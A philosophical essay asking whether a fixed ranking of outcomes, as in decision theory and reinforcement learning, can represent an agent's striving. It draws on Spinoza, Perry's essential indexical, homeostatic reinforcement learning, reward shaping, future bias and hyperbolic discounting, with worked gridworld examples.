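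This reply is stronger than Jonas allowed. An employee can put all her energy into a goal that her manager chose, and we would still say she is striving. Conversely, a self-made goal need not involve any concern. In the 1940s, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that changed its own internal connections at random whenever one of its variables left a range he had chosen, and stopped when it found a stable arrangement. Suppose that a later machine also had to repair the parts that did the correcting, and fell apart if it failed. It would have something much closer to a goal of its own, but we could still ask whether it cared about falling apart.

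There are two disputes here. One is whether a system produces the conditions for its own activity, which biologists can investigate. The other is whether the outcome matters to the system, which is harder to settle with evidence. Jonas was asking this second question, and he answered it from experience. Di Paolo leaves open whether something that does not metabolise could have purposes of its own.

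The cybernetic account has another limit, unrelated to metabolism. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper about AI assistants, points out that feedback explains how a system steers towards an active target, but not how one of several targets becomes the important one. In his example, an assistant notices a warning from its user's work, some family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. Nothing in the signals determines which to deal with first. A preference ordering can help here by ranking an injured child above a failing computer at work. Unlike a torpedo, which has only one target and so needs no ranking, most animals have several and must choose among them as well as steer.

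### Must the end lie ahead?

An agent can strive to stay in a state it has already reached. The torpedo that has yet to reach the ship and the cheetah that has yet to eat the antelope suggest that striving needs a future end state. But a swimmer who holds her position beside a rock against a current works hard the whole time, even though she is always where she wants to be. If she succeeds completely, she never drifts more than a few centimetres.

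Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) contains the best-known account of a striving that has no end point. In Part III, Spinoza claims that each thing strives, as far as it can, to persevere in its being (proposition 6). He identifies this striving, or *conatus*, with the thing's actual essence (proposition 7), so a thing strives for as long as it exists. He also claims that the striving involves an indefinite time rather than a limited one (proposition 8). He argues that if it contained a time limit, the thing's own power would be enough to end its existence when the time ran out, which contradicts his earlier claim that only an external cause can destroy a thing (proposition 4).

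Proposition 4 is hard to believe of a candle, which seems to use itself up. And even if nothing in a stone tends to destroy it, it does not follow that the stone is striving to continue. Because *conatus* belongs to every individual thing, it is too broad to explain the difference between the two neighbours, or between a stone and a dog. But Spinoza's idea of persevering makes good sense for the swimmer and for living things generally, because they have to keep doing something to stay as they are, and they never finish.

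To strive to stay beside the rock, the swimmer needs a future in which she could drift away, but not one in which she finally arrives. A defender of the end state can reply that she is striving for a later condition, which is to be beside the rock a minute from now. Socrates gave this reply about the healthy man, and it is partly right, since no stroke can change where she already is. But being beside the rock in a minute is just like being beside it now, and getting there will not complete anything.

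Contrary to the usual view, Spinoza also claims in a note to proposition 9 that we judge things good because we strive for them, not the other way around. If he is right, an agent's ranking is a record of its strivings and cannot explain them. That would be a serious problem for the explanatory reading of a utility function, but not for the as-if reading.

Aristotle approached the question through grammar, asking in *Metaphysics* Theta 6 whether a person can be doing something and have done it at the same time. This is possible with seeing and living well, which are complete at every moment because their end lies in doing them. But someone who is building a house has not yet built it, and someone who is learning a thing has not yet learned it. Such activities are complete only when they reach a limit, and then they stop.

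The walker's crossing is incomplete in this sense. While she is walking to cell 5, she has not yet walked there, and once she has, she is no longer walking there. But if she only wants a stroll, then by cell 3 she is strolling and has already strolled, and if rain sends her indoors, she has still had her stroll. She might pass through cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 in either case, so we can't tell from those cells alone whether rain would have interrupted something. That depends on what she was walking for.

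Complete activities can involve striving too. Even seeing a still picture, which seems effortless, requires constant activity. Di Paolo, correcting Jonas, notes that our eyes must constantly scan, focus and follow contours to give us a steady, clear image. Most of this happens without our noticing, so it may not be striving in the full sense. But a person trying to follow a conversation in a noisy room is certainly striving. She leans in, watches the speaker's lips and guesses at the words she missed. She has been following the conversation all along, but she has to keep making these corrections to continue following it.

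C. Thi Nguyen's *Games* (2020) describes people who pursue an end state but don't ultimately care about reaching it. An *achievement player* plays because winning is valuable to her, either in itself or for what it brings. A *striving player* takes on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen argues that this reverses the usual relation between means and ends, since in ordinary life we take the means for the sake of the end.

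He supports the distinction with what he calls stupid games, in which failing is the fun part, but only if one is really trying to succeed. In Twister, for example, the players contort themselves to reach coloured spots on a mat and sooner or later collapse in a heap. Collapsing on purpose isn't funny, so they have to try to stay up, although an evening on which nobody fell would be a disappointment. Neither a desire to win nor a desire to collapse would alone give the players reason both to put off the collapse and to enjoy it.

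Suppose the walker makes a game of hopping to cell 5 on one foot. A friend offers to carry her there and she refuses. If we rank only the final cells, her refusal makes no sense, since the friend would take her to the best cell with less effort. We do better if we rank histories in which she hops the whole way above those in which someone carries her. But this ranking does not describe what she attends to during the game. While she wobbles in cell 3, she is thinking about cell 5. If she thought instead about having a satisfying struggle, she might slow down to prolong it, and then she would no longer quite be playing the game.

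Nguyen thinks the player really wants to win while she plays, though a sceptic may say she only pretends to. This fits how people behave at a chessboard, where their pulses rise and they groan at their blunders. People can come to care about an outcome because they have decided to play, and they can stop caring when the game ends. This also counts against tying all concern to survival, as Jonas tends to do.

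### When an activity is striving

The swimmer, the listener and the striving player all have an aim, but only the player has a finish ahead of her, and she does not play in order to reach it. All three activities can go wrong by some standard, and the agent responds when they do. Striving therefore requires an activity that is going on now, so the man who merely wants to play the piano is not striving, however highly he ranks playing.

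The agent must also correct the activity for the sake of an end, which may be a state to reach or an activity to keep up. A walker who meets no obstacles is still striving if she would step around one. A marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after someone nudges it is not striving, because it does nothing for the sake of returning, and by the cybernetic definition its movement is passive. The snake's strike has an end, but the snake does not correct the strike once it has begun, so the strike is an aimed action and not a case of striving.

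Writers disagree about whether striving also requires that the outcome matter to the agent. Jonas holds that it does, and Anscombe suggests something similar by restricting trying to creatures with sensation. Rosenblueth and his co-authors leave this third condition out of their definition. A homing torpedo strives if the condition is dropped, but otherwise only behaves as a striving thing would. If the condition is kept, even a complete description of another system's behaviour may not show whether it strives or only behaves as if it does. A theorist who uses rankings on the as-if reading doesn't need the condition, but one who uses them to explain why an agent keeps going has to decide whether ranking higher is the same as mattering more to the agent.

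## How a fixed ranking can produce directed movement

A defender of rankings can agree that a ranking of outcomes is not itself an activity, as striving is, but she claims that a fixed ranking is enough to produce striving when the agent also has a choice rule and beliefs about its current situation and what its actions would do. Decision theory supplies all of these, so it would be unfair to judge the ranking without them.

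### Where the direction comes from

Suppose again that the walker's only reward is 1 for the step that ends her walk in cell 5, and that her discount factor is 0.9. The *value* of a cell is the discounted reward she can expect from there if she acts as well as possible. Cell 4 has a value of 1 because she can collect the reward on her next step. Cell 3 is one step further away, so its value is 0.9, and cells 2 and 1 have values of 0.81 and 0.729. The simple ranking ties these four cells, but their values rise towards cell 5 because they combine the ranking with a map of the row and a preference for arriving sooner.

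In cell 2 she can now compare her options. A step right takes her to a cell with a value of 0.9, which is worth 0.81 after one step's discount. Standing still is worth 0.729 and stepping left about 0.656, so she steps right, and in cell 3 she compares again. If a gust of wind then blows her back to cell 1, her ranking, her map and the four values stay the same, and only her location changes. The best option there is again a step right, so she needs no separate instruction for recovering from gusts.

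The walker's direction depends on her map as much as on her ranking. Suppose she learns of a tunnel that leads from cell 1 to cell 5 in a single step. Cell 1 now has a value of 1. From cell 2, going left is worth 0.9 and going right only 0.81, so she turns round, although her ranking hasn't changed.

A thermostat cannot turn round in this way. Levine imagines wiring one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder still. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would have to keep track of what causes what. Levine reports a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel that makes a related idea precise. If an agent copes with a large enough family of multi-step goals, one can work out from its policy alone how likely each action is to lead to each result. For goals that chain together n smaller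 goals, the error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem concerns what one can extract from the agent's behaviour, so it fits the as-if reading, but it does not establish that the agent contains anything like a map.

The walker also has to find out where she is. Suppose that in thick fog she reaches cell 3, then wanders back to cell 1 without realising it. She takes two steps to the right and stops in cell 3, believing she is in cell 5. Nothing is wrong with her ranking or her choice rule. If she had noticed a bench that she knows is in cell 2, she would have kept going.

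In Levine's model, an agent revises its belief about the current state by predicting where its last action should have taken it, then correcting that prediction using what it observes. Only this belief changes, while the utility function and the model of the world stay fixed. An agent can therefore respond to new observations while following a ranking it settled in advance.

### Rewarding progress

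So far, the walker's distance from her goal has affected her only through her beliefs, but one can also write the distance into the reward. Let D(t) be the number of cells between the walker and cell 5 after t steps, and let each step earn

D(t) − D(t+1).

A step towards cell 5 earns 1, a step away from it earns −1, and standing still earns 0. This looks like a reward for striving, because it depends on whether she is getting closer, not on where she is.

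Without discounting, the appearance is misleading. When we add up the rewards, every distance between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and the total after T steps is D(0) − D(T). If the walker goes straight from cell 2 to cell 5, her distances are 3, 2, 1, 0 and her total is 3. If she visits cell 1 on the way, her distances are 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, but her total is the same, as it would be for any route from cell 2 that ends in cell 5, however long.

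Discounting stops the terms from cancelling completely. The total is now

[D(0) − D(1)] + γ[D(1) − D(2)] + γ²[D(2) − D(3)] + …

Here D(1) appears once with weight −1 and once with weight γ, which leaves −(1−γ). D(2) appears with weights −γ and γ², which leaves −γ(1−γ), and so on. If the walk goes on for ever and the distances stay bounded, the total is

D(0) − (1−γ)[D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) + …].

The walker cannot change D(0), since it depends only on where she starts. She therefore gets the highest total by making the sum in brackets as small as possible, which means keeping her discounted distances from cell 5 low. So a reward that seems to be for change ranks histories exactly as a penalty on her distance from cell 5 in each state would.

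With γ = 0.9, the direct route earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The formula gives the same result, 3 − 0.1 × (2 + 0.9) = 2.71. The detour earns −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 = 2.0951. If she hesitates for one step in cell 2 and then goes straight, she earns 2.439, so discounting lowers the total for delay as well as for going the wrong way.

The same reward can keep her in cell 5 after she arrives, because staying earns 0, while stepping out and coming back earns −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. Similarly, the swimmer beside her rock makes no progress but has a reason to keep swimming, because she would lose more by drifting away than she would gain by returning.

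A walker who is penalised for distance will not always take the quickest route. The tunnel gets her from cell 2 to cell 5 in two steps instead of three, but the first step is back to cell 1. Her progress reward for that route is −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, which is less than the 2.71 for walking straight there, so she ignores the tunnel. In a similar row of six cells, with the goal in cell 6, she would take the tunnel, because it would earn her 3.5 and walking would earn 3.439. Letting D count the steps still needed, including any through the tunnel, would avoid this problem. But then D would depend on the map and would no longer measure only how far the walker's condition is from the one she wants.

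### Hunger, fever and drink

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Keramati and Gutkin based a theory of animal motivation on this reward. Physiologists had explained eating and shivering as ways of correcting departures from a *setpoint*, such as normal body temperature. That explains why a hungry animal should eat, but not how it learns the long series of actions that leads to food. Reinforcement learning explains how animals learn such series but takes the rewards as given. Keramati and Gutkin connected the two accounts by deriving the rewards from the setpoint.

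In this model, the animal's internal condition is a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as glucose or temperature. The *drive* is the distance from this point to the setpoint. The reward for an outcome is how much it reduces the drive.

A fixed drive function can make the same meal worth very different amounts. Suppose for simplicity that the drive is the square of the animal's distance from its ideal level of food, and that a meal supplies 2 units. If the animal is 6 units short, the meal reduces the drive from 36 to 16, a reward of 20. If it is 2 units short, the reward is 4. If it is already at its ideal level, the reward is −4, because the meal takes it past that level. Food is more rewarding when the animal is hungrier, but the animal's ranking of internal conditions stays the same.

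Keramati and Gutkin prove that rewarding progress is equivalent to penalising distance for paths that end at the setpoint. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) proves a version for continuous time, in which the logarithm of the discount factor replaces the factor −(1−γ). Keramati and Gutkin also use the equivalence to explain why animals discount future rewards at all. They argue that an animal that did not discount could let its condition get dangerously bad and make up for it at any later time.

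They illustrate the argument with an hour's walk over hills, where height stands for drive. A walker who gives more weight to the near future goes down at once and stays in the valley as long as possible before climbing to her pickup point. They say that without discounting, her summed height would depend only on where she starts and finishes. This is mistaken, because it is true of the sum of her climbs and descents but not of her summed height, which is lower for an hour in a valley than for an hour on a ridge. In the row of cells, the distances after the first step add up to 3 on the direct route and 10 on the detour, so a walker who did not discount would still go straight if we penalised her for distance itself. Discounting is necessary if the reward is for progress, but it is not necessary for stability.

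The theory explains better than simple feedback how an animal can act before anything has gone wrong. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Their temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

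Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern with 500 simulated agents, which could respond to the signal by raising their temperature or do nothing. The agents learned to raise it. When the signal comes, the agent is at its setpoint and has no error to correct. Warming itself temporarily moves it away from the setpoint, which makes sense only because of what it has learned to expect.

An agent may also have to increase its total deviation before it can reduce it. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of fever. An infection disturbs the immune system, and the body raises its temperature, which adds a second deviation but helps to defeat the infection. The total deviation over time is smaller than it would be without the fever. Similarly, the walker in the row of six cells steps back to cell 1 to take the tunnel.

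The exact shape of a fixed ranking also affects the behaviour it produces. Older models assumed that an animal tries only to stay above its setpoint, which gives a sated animal no reason to make itself hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin assume that it tries to stay as close to the setpoint as possible. They simulated an agent that presses a lever for doses of 1 gram, which drop without warning to 0.125 grams. If the agent tries to stay close to the setpoint, it waits for the usual interval, finds the next dose far too small, and presses many times in quick succession. If it tries to stay above the setpoint, it goes directly from a slow, steady rate of pressing to a faster one. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) represents both kinds of goal as maximising expected utility, with a different utility function for each.

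In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) object that a drive is usually a limit to respect, not a quantity to optimise. Temperatures that are too high or too low kill, but an animal within the safe range may have no reason to get closer to the middle. A ranking can allow for this by ranking all the safe temperatures equally. Their harder cases involve keeping the *risk* of death below a limit while gathering food, which raises the question of what rewards can express at all. They also note that homeostatic theories rely on evolution to explain where the setpoints come from. Keramati and Gutkin admit that their theory does not yet cover rewards without a known setpoint, such as company or novelty, and that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young.

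### Hints that leave the ranking alone

Programmers often reward a learning system for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*, because the reward they care about comes too rarely to learn from. This can go badly wrong. Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe how Randløv and Alstrøm trained a system to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer and did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. Similarly, if the walker earned 1 for each step to the right and nothing for each step to the left, she would go back and forth between cells 2 and 3. That would earn her about 5.26, while walking directly to cell 5, where the walk ends, would earn 2.71.

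Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a safe way to give such hints. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to each state s. For every step from a state s to a state s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding this never changes which policies are best. Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the rewards, may lead the agent to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

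To use distance as a hint, the designer can set Φ equal to −D. The extra reward is then D(t) − γD(t+1), which differs from Keramati and Gutkin's reward only by the factor γ. This factor makes a large difference because, over an endless run, the discounted hints add up to D(0) whatever the walker does. If she starts in cell 2 and never moves, she receives 3 − 2.7 = 0.3 at every step, and the discounted total is 3. If she walks straight to cell 5 and stays there, the total is also 3.

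The table compares three routes from cell 2, all with γ = 0.9.

| Route | Distances | Reward for progress | 1 for arriving | 1 for arriving, plus hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2.71 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| Detour through cell 1 | 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2.0951 | 0.6561 | 3.6561 |
| Tunnel from cell 1 | 3, 4, 0 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.9 |

The hints add 3 to every route, so the tunnel is still the best way to arrive. The reward for progress puts the direct route first. Some simple algebra explains why:

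D(t) − D(t+1) = [D(t) − γD(t+1)] − (1−γ)D(t+1).

The part in square brackets is the hint, which has no effect on the order of the routes. The rest is a penalty on distance, which determines that order. When γ is 1, the penalty vanishes, so an undiscounted reward for progress ranks a straight walk and a detour equally.

Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, an agent that receives hints updates its estimates in the same way as an agent that receives none but starts with different estimates of how good each action is. Telling the walker that she is "getting warmer" therefore changes her initial beliefs about the way to cell 5, but not her goal. Good hints help her learn faster, and poor ones can slow her down.

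### Goals as target distributions

One can also state a goal without mentioning rewards, as a probability distribution over observations. In *active inference*, an approach from theoretical neuroscience, an agent's *goal distribution* gives high probability to the observations it would like to receive. Levine describes a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold is very improbable under this distribution, and in that sense surprising, so the creature puts on a coat.

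This may seem quite different from ranking outcomes, but Levine gives a simple translation between the two. If g is the goal distribution and x₁, x₂ and so on are the observations in a history τ, the utility of that history is

u(τ) = log g(x₁) + log g(x₂) + …

Suppose the walker can see which cell she is in, and that g makes each cell twice as probable as the one to its left. Cell 5 gets a probability of 16/31, cell 4 gets 8/31, and so on down to 1/31 for cell 1. With logarithms to base 2, an observation's utility falls by 1 for each cell of distance from cell 5. The distances add up to 6 for the history 2, 3, 4, 5 and to 12 for 2, 1, 2, 3, so the first history is better by 6. Keramati and Gutkin make the same connection starting from drive. They treat an animal's drive as its surprise at being in a certain internal condition, so its species rarely occupies conditions with a high drive.

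The walker who maximises this utility tries to spend all of her time in cell 5, not 16/31 of it, because cell 5 has the highest probability. The other cells' probabilities only determine how bad it is to be in them.

The translation captures how active inference scores observations against the goal, but it leaves out the value the theory places on information the agent expects to gain about its hidden state. In the fog, an ordinary utility maximiser looks for the bench only if knowing her position would help her choose later steps. An active predictor values the sight of the bench directly, which Levine describes as a substitute for planning that takes less computation. The translation also works only for utilities that add up observation by observation. It cannot express the wish to have visited cell 5 once, since a second visit would add to the total again.

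### Preferring without wanting

These models all include a choice rule that makes the agent pursue whatever ranks highest. Without that rule, a ranking need not lead to any pursuit, and even with it there may be nothing the agent can do. For example, someone watching a race on television may rank every possible order of finish, but she cannot affect the result.

A person may also act on a preference without wanting what she chooses. A passenger on a burning ship with no lifeboats may prefer drowning to burning, and jump without wanting to drown. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. The passenger wants to jump only in the behavioural sense.

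In *What does decision theory have to do with wanting?*, Phillips-Brown (2021) argues against the common view that people want whatever they rank best among certain alternatives. He imagines a kidnapper who forces you either to shoot one of two people or to let both be shot. Shooting one is better, but it is natural to say that you don't want to do it. A severely depressed person may likewise prefer some things to others yet want nothing.

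An option does not have to be best to be wanted, either. Someone going out to dinner may want to go to the ramen shop even though she would like the pizzeria more. Ramen might still be best in one respect and pizza in another, so Phillips-Brown describes a draw in which most tickets are worthless, a red one is worth $50 and a blue one $100. People want to draw the red ticket, although it is not better than the blue one in any respect.

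He proposes instead that people want what is *good enough*. In the simplest version, something is good enough if its expected value reaches a certain threshold. Both restaurants reach it, but neither of the kidnapper's options does. The proposal also explains how a parent can want her daughter to take over the family business and want her not to, since both outcomes may be good enough even though they cannot each be better than the other.

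If this is right, wanting requires a threshold for "good enough", which a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function lacks because it has no natural zero. Robert van Rooij suggested that the threshold might be the value the agent expects overall, given her beliefs. This can be calculated from her utilities and beliefs alone, but it gives the wrong answer about the kidnapper. In that case, the value you expect overall is the average value of the two options, weighted by how likely you think you are to take each. Shooting one person is better than that average unless you are certain you will do it, so you would count as wanting to shoot.

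Some of the difference between preferring and wanting may come from how we talk. Phillips-Brown points out that if a friend is driving and asks whether to turn right for pizza or left for ramen, it is no longer true to say that the diner wants to go to the ramen shop. Nothing in her mind has changed since she said that she wanted both, so a model of her mind need not include a threshold that depends on the conversation. The depressed person is harder to explain in this way, because she lacks something that other people have, regardless of the conversation she is in.

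### One part of an agent

The obvious reply is that nobody meant a utility function to represent a whole agent. Decision theory has always represented beliefs and the choice rule separately, so a utility function need not explain action by itself. The blog post *Pleasure and Desire* defends a similar division in psychology. On its account, desires only help to calculate the expected value of each option, and the resulting intention, rather than the desire, is supposed to make the world fit the mind. If that account is right, having a desire, like having a utility function, does not by itself amount to pursuing anything.

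This reply is fair, and it answers the objection that a ranking does not move. The passenger who jumps from the ship and swims hard away from the flames is clearly striving, and we can explain each stroke by her preferences, beliefs and abilities without supposing that she wants to be in the sea.

But the reply also changes the defender's claim. The ranking now represents the striving only together with the other parts, and its own contribution may be small. Even the full set of parts is not yet an agent in motion. If the walker's ranking, her map of the row, her position at noon and her rule for choosing a step were printed on a sheet of paper, a reader could work out her next move. To work out the move after that, someone would have to replace her old position on the sheet with the new one.

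## A ranking without a present moment

The sheet of paper goes out of date because the walker's position changes, but her ranking can stay the same all day. Some critics think this is exactly what is wrong with it. Suppose a bus leaves from cell 5 at noon and the walker wants to catch it. She ranks every history in which she is in cell 5 at noon above every history in which she is not. At 11:55 her end is ahead of her, and at 12:05 she has either reached it or missed it, but her ranking is the same at both times. This suggests an argument:

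1. An agent strives toward an end only while that end is still ahead.
2. Whether an end is ahead, reached or missed depends on which moment is present.
3. A tenseless ranking of histories is the same whichever moment is present.
4. So a tenseless ranking does not settle whether the agent's end is ahead, reached or missed.
5. So a tenseless ranking alone cannot represent an agent as striving toward an end.

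Step 3 follows from the definition of "tenseless", and step 2 is hard to deny. Step 1 is less secure. It does not cover the swimmer beside her rock, who strives without having an end ahead of her. It is also false of a walker with a slow watch who runs for the bus at 12:02. She is striving to catch the bus, although she has already missed it. Her striving depends on her belief that she can still catch it, and decision theory represents beliefs separately from the ranking.

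### The professor who gets up

John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he suddenly gets up and goes. He still has the same desire and the same belief about when the meeting begins, but he has now also come to believe that it begins *now*.

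"Now" is an *indexical*, a word like "I" or "here" whose reference depends on who uses it and when. Perry argues that we cannot replace it with a date and still explain what the professor does. If the professor thought it was five o'clock, his belief that the meeting began at noon would not make him walk down the hall. Perry calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is "locating beliefs". For example, two lost campers might believe everything in the same guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are looking at.

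The professor's preferences do not have to change for him to get up. Suppose that being on time is worth 10 to him and that leaving his desk at the wrong hour costs him 1 in lost work. If he thinks the probability that it is noon is p, getting up is better than sitting still by

10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1.

When p is 0.05, this value is −0.45 and he stays where he is. When he looks at the clock, p rises to nearly 1 and the value rises to nearly 10. The figures of 10 and 1 stay the same throughout.

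He does have to keep his locating beliefs up to date. Perry describes how someone may keep the same belief about noon, that the meeting begins then, by thinking first that the meeting will begin, then that it is beginning, and finally that it has begun. The appropriate actions are, in turn, to prepare, to go and to apologise. Rip Van Winkle slept for twenty years without making such adjustments, and woke up believing that he was a young man.

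Perry's critics include Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that indexicals have no special role in explaining action. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* says that many participants in the resulting debate have ignored its central issues. But even if these critics are right, it does not follow that the present has to appear in the professor's preferences. A homing torpedo has no beliefs about the time, and the arrival of the signal determines when it turns.

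### Being glad that something is over

Relief is harder to explain this way. In *Thank goodness that's over*, Prior (1959) pointed out that someone who says those words is not thanking goodness that the thing ended on a certain date, or that it ended at the same time as her remark. "Why should anyone thank goodness for that?" he asked.

Suppose a woman knows her headache will end at three o'clock, and at three it does. Like the professor, she acquires a new locating belief. But his belief mattered because he needed it to know when to act, and she has nothing to do. If she cared only about how much headache her life contains, she would have no reason to be glad when it ends, since her life contains exactly as much as she expected. She seems to prefer that the pain be past.

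The philosopher Derek Parfit's best-known example makes it less convincing to reply that relief is a feeling and not a preference. A patient wakes up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or he will have a painful one-hour operation tomorrow. *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future* (Lee and colleagues, 2020) explains that Parfit claimed people would prefer to have already had the ten-hour operation. Philosophers call this preference *future bias*. It need not be absolute. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* reports that two sets of experiments count against the claim that people give past pains and pleasures no weight.

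Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, uses a similar case to show how future bias changes a person's preferences over time. On Monday, a patient learns that she will have either a four-hour operation on Tuesday or a two-hour operation on Thursday. Either would be painful, and she will not remember it afterwards. On Monday she prefers the two-hour operation. When she wakes on Wednesday, not knowing whether she has had an operation, she hopes she has already had the four-hour one.

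She has learned nothing new about the operations, and her basic ends have not changed, since she dislikes pain as much as before. Her new belief that it is Wednesday does not explain the change the way the professor's belief explained his. A belief can affect how likely she thinks each history is, or what she can do about it, but she compares the same two histories on both days and ranks them in opposite orders, so no single tenseless ranking fits both days.

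### Marking the present

The standard repair is David Lewis's proposal that the contents of attitudes are sets of *centred worlds*, which are possible worlds with a person and a time marked in them. With only one agent, we can use a centred history, which needs only a time marked. We can then rank the history containing the Tuesday operation twice, once with Monday marked as "now" and once with Wednesday.

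Suppose that each hour of pain still to come counts as −1 and each hour of past pain counts as −w, where w is a number between 0 and 1. The patient's utilities are then:

| History | "Now" is Monday | "Now" is Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours of pain on Tuesday | −4 | −4w |
| Two hours of pain on Thursday | −2 | −2 |

On Monday the Thursday operation is better, but on Wednesday the Tuesday operation is better if w is less than 1/2. In Parfit's example the ten past hours are better than the one future hour only if w is less than 1/10, so someone could be future-biased about Dougherty's patient but not about Parfit's.

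The table also represents Prior's relief. The top row gives a single history a utility of −4 before the operation and a higher utility, −4w, after it. A tenseless ranking contains that history only once, so it cannot rank it higher after the operation than before.

Perry was not satisfied with a similar device, which makes a belief's content true or false relative to a person and a time. He imagined that the professor studies indexicals and has written "My meeting starts now" on his board. The professor could believe for hours that this sentence is true for him at noon, and still be sitting there when noon came. On Lewis's view, though, the belief that gets him up is that he himself is *at* a marked point where the sentence is true, not just that the sentence is true at some such point.

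This matters for step 4 of the argument because a ranking of centred histories does not settle which moment is present either. The table has one column for Monday and another for Wednesday, and the patient has to look at a calendar to know which applies. Even if we ranked the walker's histories with every minute from 11:55 to 12:05 marked in turn, she would still need a watch to know whether to run. So putting tense into the preferences does not remove the need for locating beliefs.

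It also has a drawback. Only one column can guide the patient's choices on any given day, so how she ranks histories depends on when she ranks them. A plan that is best by Monday's ranking may be one she would rather abandon on Wednesday.

### Plans that fall apart

Future rewards can produce the same kind of conflict. Suppose a woman values a reward of size A, due in t days, at A/(1 + t), a pattern economists call *hyperbolic discounting*. She can have either 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31.

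| Judged on | 100 on day 30 | 110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100/31 ≈ 3.23 | 110/32 ≈ 3.44 |
| Day 21 | 100/10 = 10 | 110/11 = 10 |
| Day 30 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 |

On day 0 she plans to wait for the 110. The two rewards tie on day 21, and after that she prefers the 100. By day 30 she thinks the 100 is worth almost twice as much as the 110. Neither reward has changed, and she has learned nothing new about them.

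The economist Robert Strotz asked when such conflicts arise. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), he imagined a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over a period and may reconsider the plan later. He weighted consumption at date t by λ(t − τ), where τ is the present date, so the weight depends on how far away the consumption is. As τ moves forward, a plan that was optimal at the start generally stops being optimal.

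The exception is what Strotz called the "harmony case". For a plan made in 1956 to still be preferred in 1957, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in both years. Each additional year of delay must therefore reduce the weight given to consumption by the same proportion. If present consumption has a weight of 1, consumption d years away must have a weight of kᵈ for some constant k. Reinforcement learning uses the same constant discounting, with γ in place of k.

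With γ = 0.95 per day, the woman compares 100γ³⁰ with 110γ³¹ on day 0, and 100 with 110γ on day 30. The second pair is the first divided by γ³⁰, so the order is the same. Since 110 × 0.95 is 104.5, she waits. With γ = 0.9, the 110 is worth only 99 on day 30, so she takes the 100, as she would have planned to on day 0. A constant discounter, whether patient or impatient, does not change her mind merely because time has passed.

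Some people who are not constant discounters do not notice the problem and keep abandoning their plans. Strotz called them spendthrifts. Others *precommit*, as Ulysses does when he has himself tied to the mast. Strotz took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though he gave up interest he could have used. When precommitment is impossible or too risky, a person can use *consistent planning*, which means choosing the best of the plans she will actually carry out. For example, if the woman knows she will take the 100 on day 30, she should not spend the 110 in advance.

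### When tense drops out

Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, argues that these reversals come from tense rather than the shape of the discount curve. Time preferences are typically tensed, because we usually measure a delay from now. Someone who in 2020 chooses a small reward in 2021 over a larger one in 2022 normally does so because 2021 is only a year away, not because she prefers that particular date.

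But under constant discounting, the choice between 100 and 110 depends only on the sizes of the rewards and the one-day gap between them, not on which day it is now, so one tenseless ranking works every day. The discounting walker in the row of cells therefore does not need a tensed ranking, even though she would like to arrive sooner.

Callender borrows an example from the economist Eric Rasmusen to show that a discount rate can vary without causing reversals. Someone might discount at 5% a year from 2029 to 2039 and at 10% from 2040 to 2050. If she ties the rates to those dates, she can calculate all the values now and stick to her plan. Her preferences could reverse if she instead tied the higher rate to "ten to twenty years from now", because that phrase refers to later years as time passes. Strotz drew the same distinction with champagne. He might value a glass on 26 September because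 the date is close or because it is his birthday, and only the first reason gets stronger as the day approaches.

This also affects what experiments can show. Suppose someone says today that he prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow, but prefers 110 on day 31 to 100 on day 30. We can conclude that he will change his mind by day 30 only if we assume that his preferences would be the same if we moved the whole situation, including the present, to another date. That assumption could be false. Perhaps today is his birthday, and he will happily wait when day 30 comes. Callender reports that in the few studies that tested people at two times, many of them violated the assumption.

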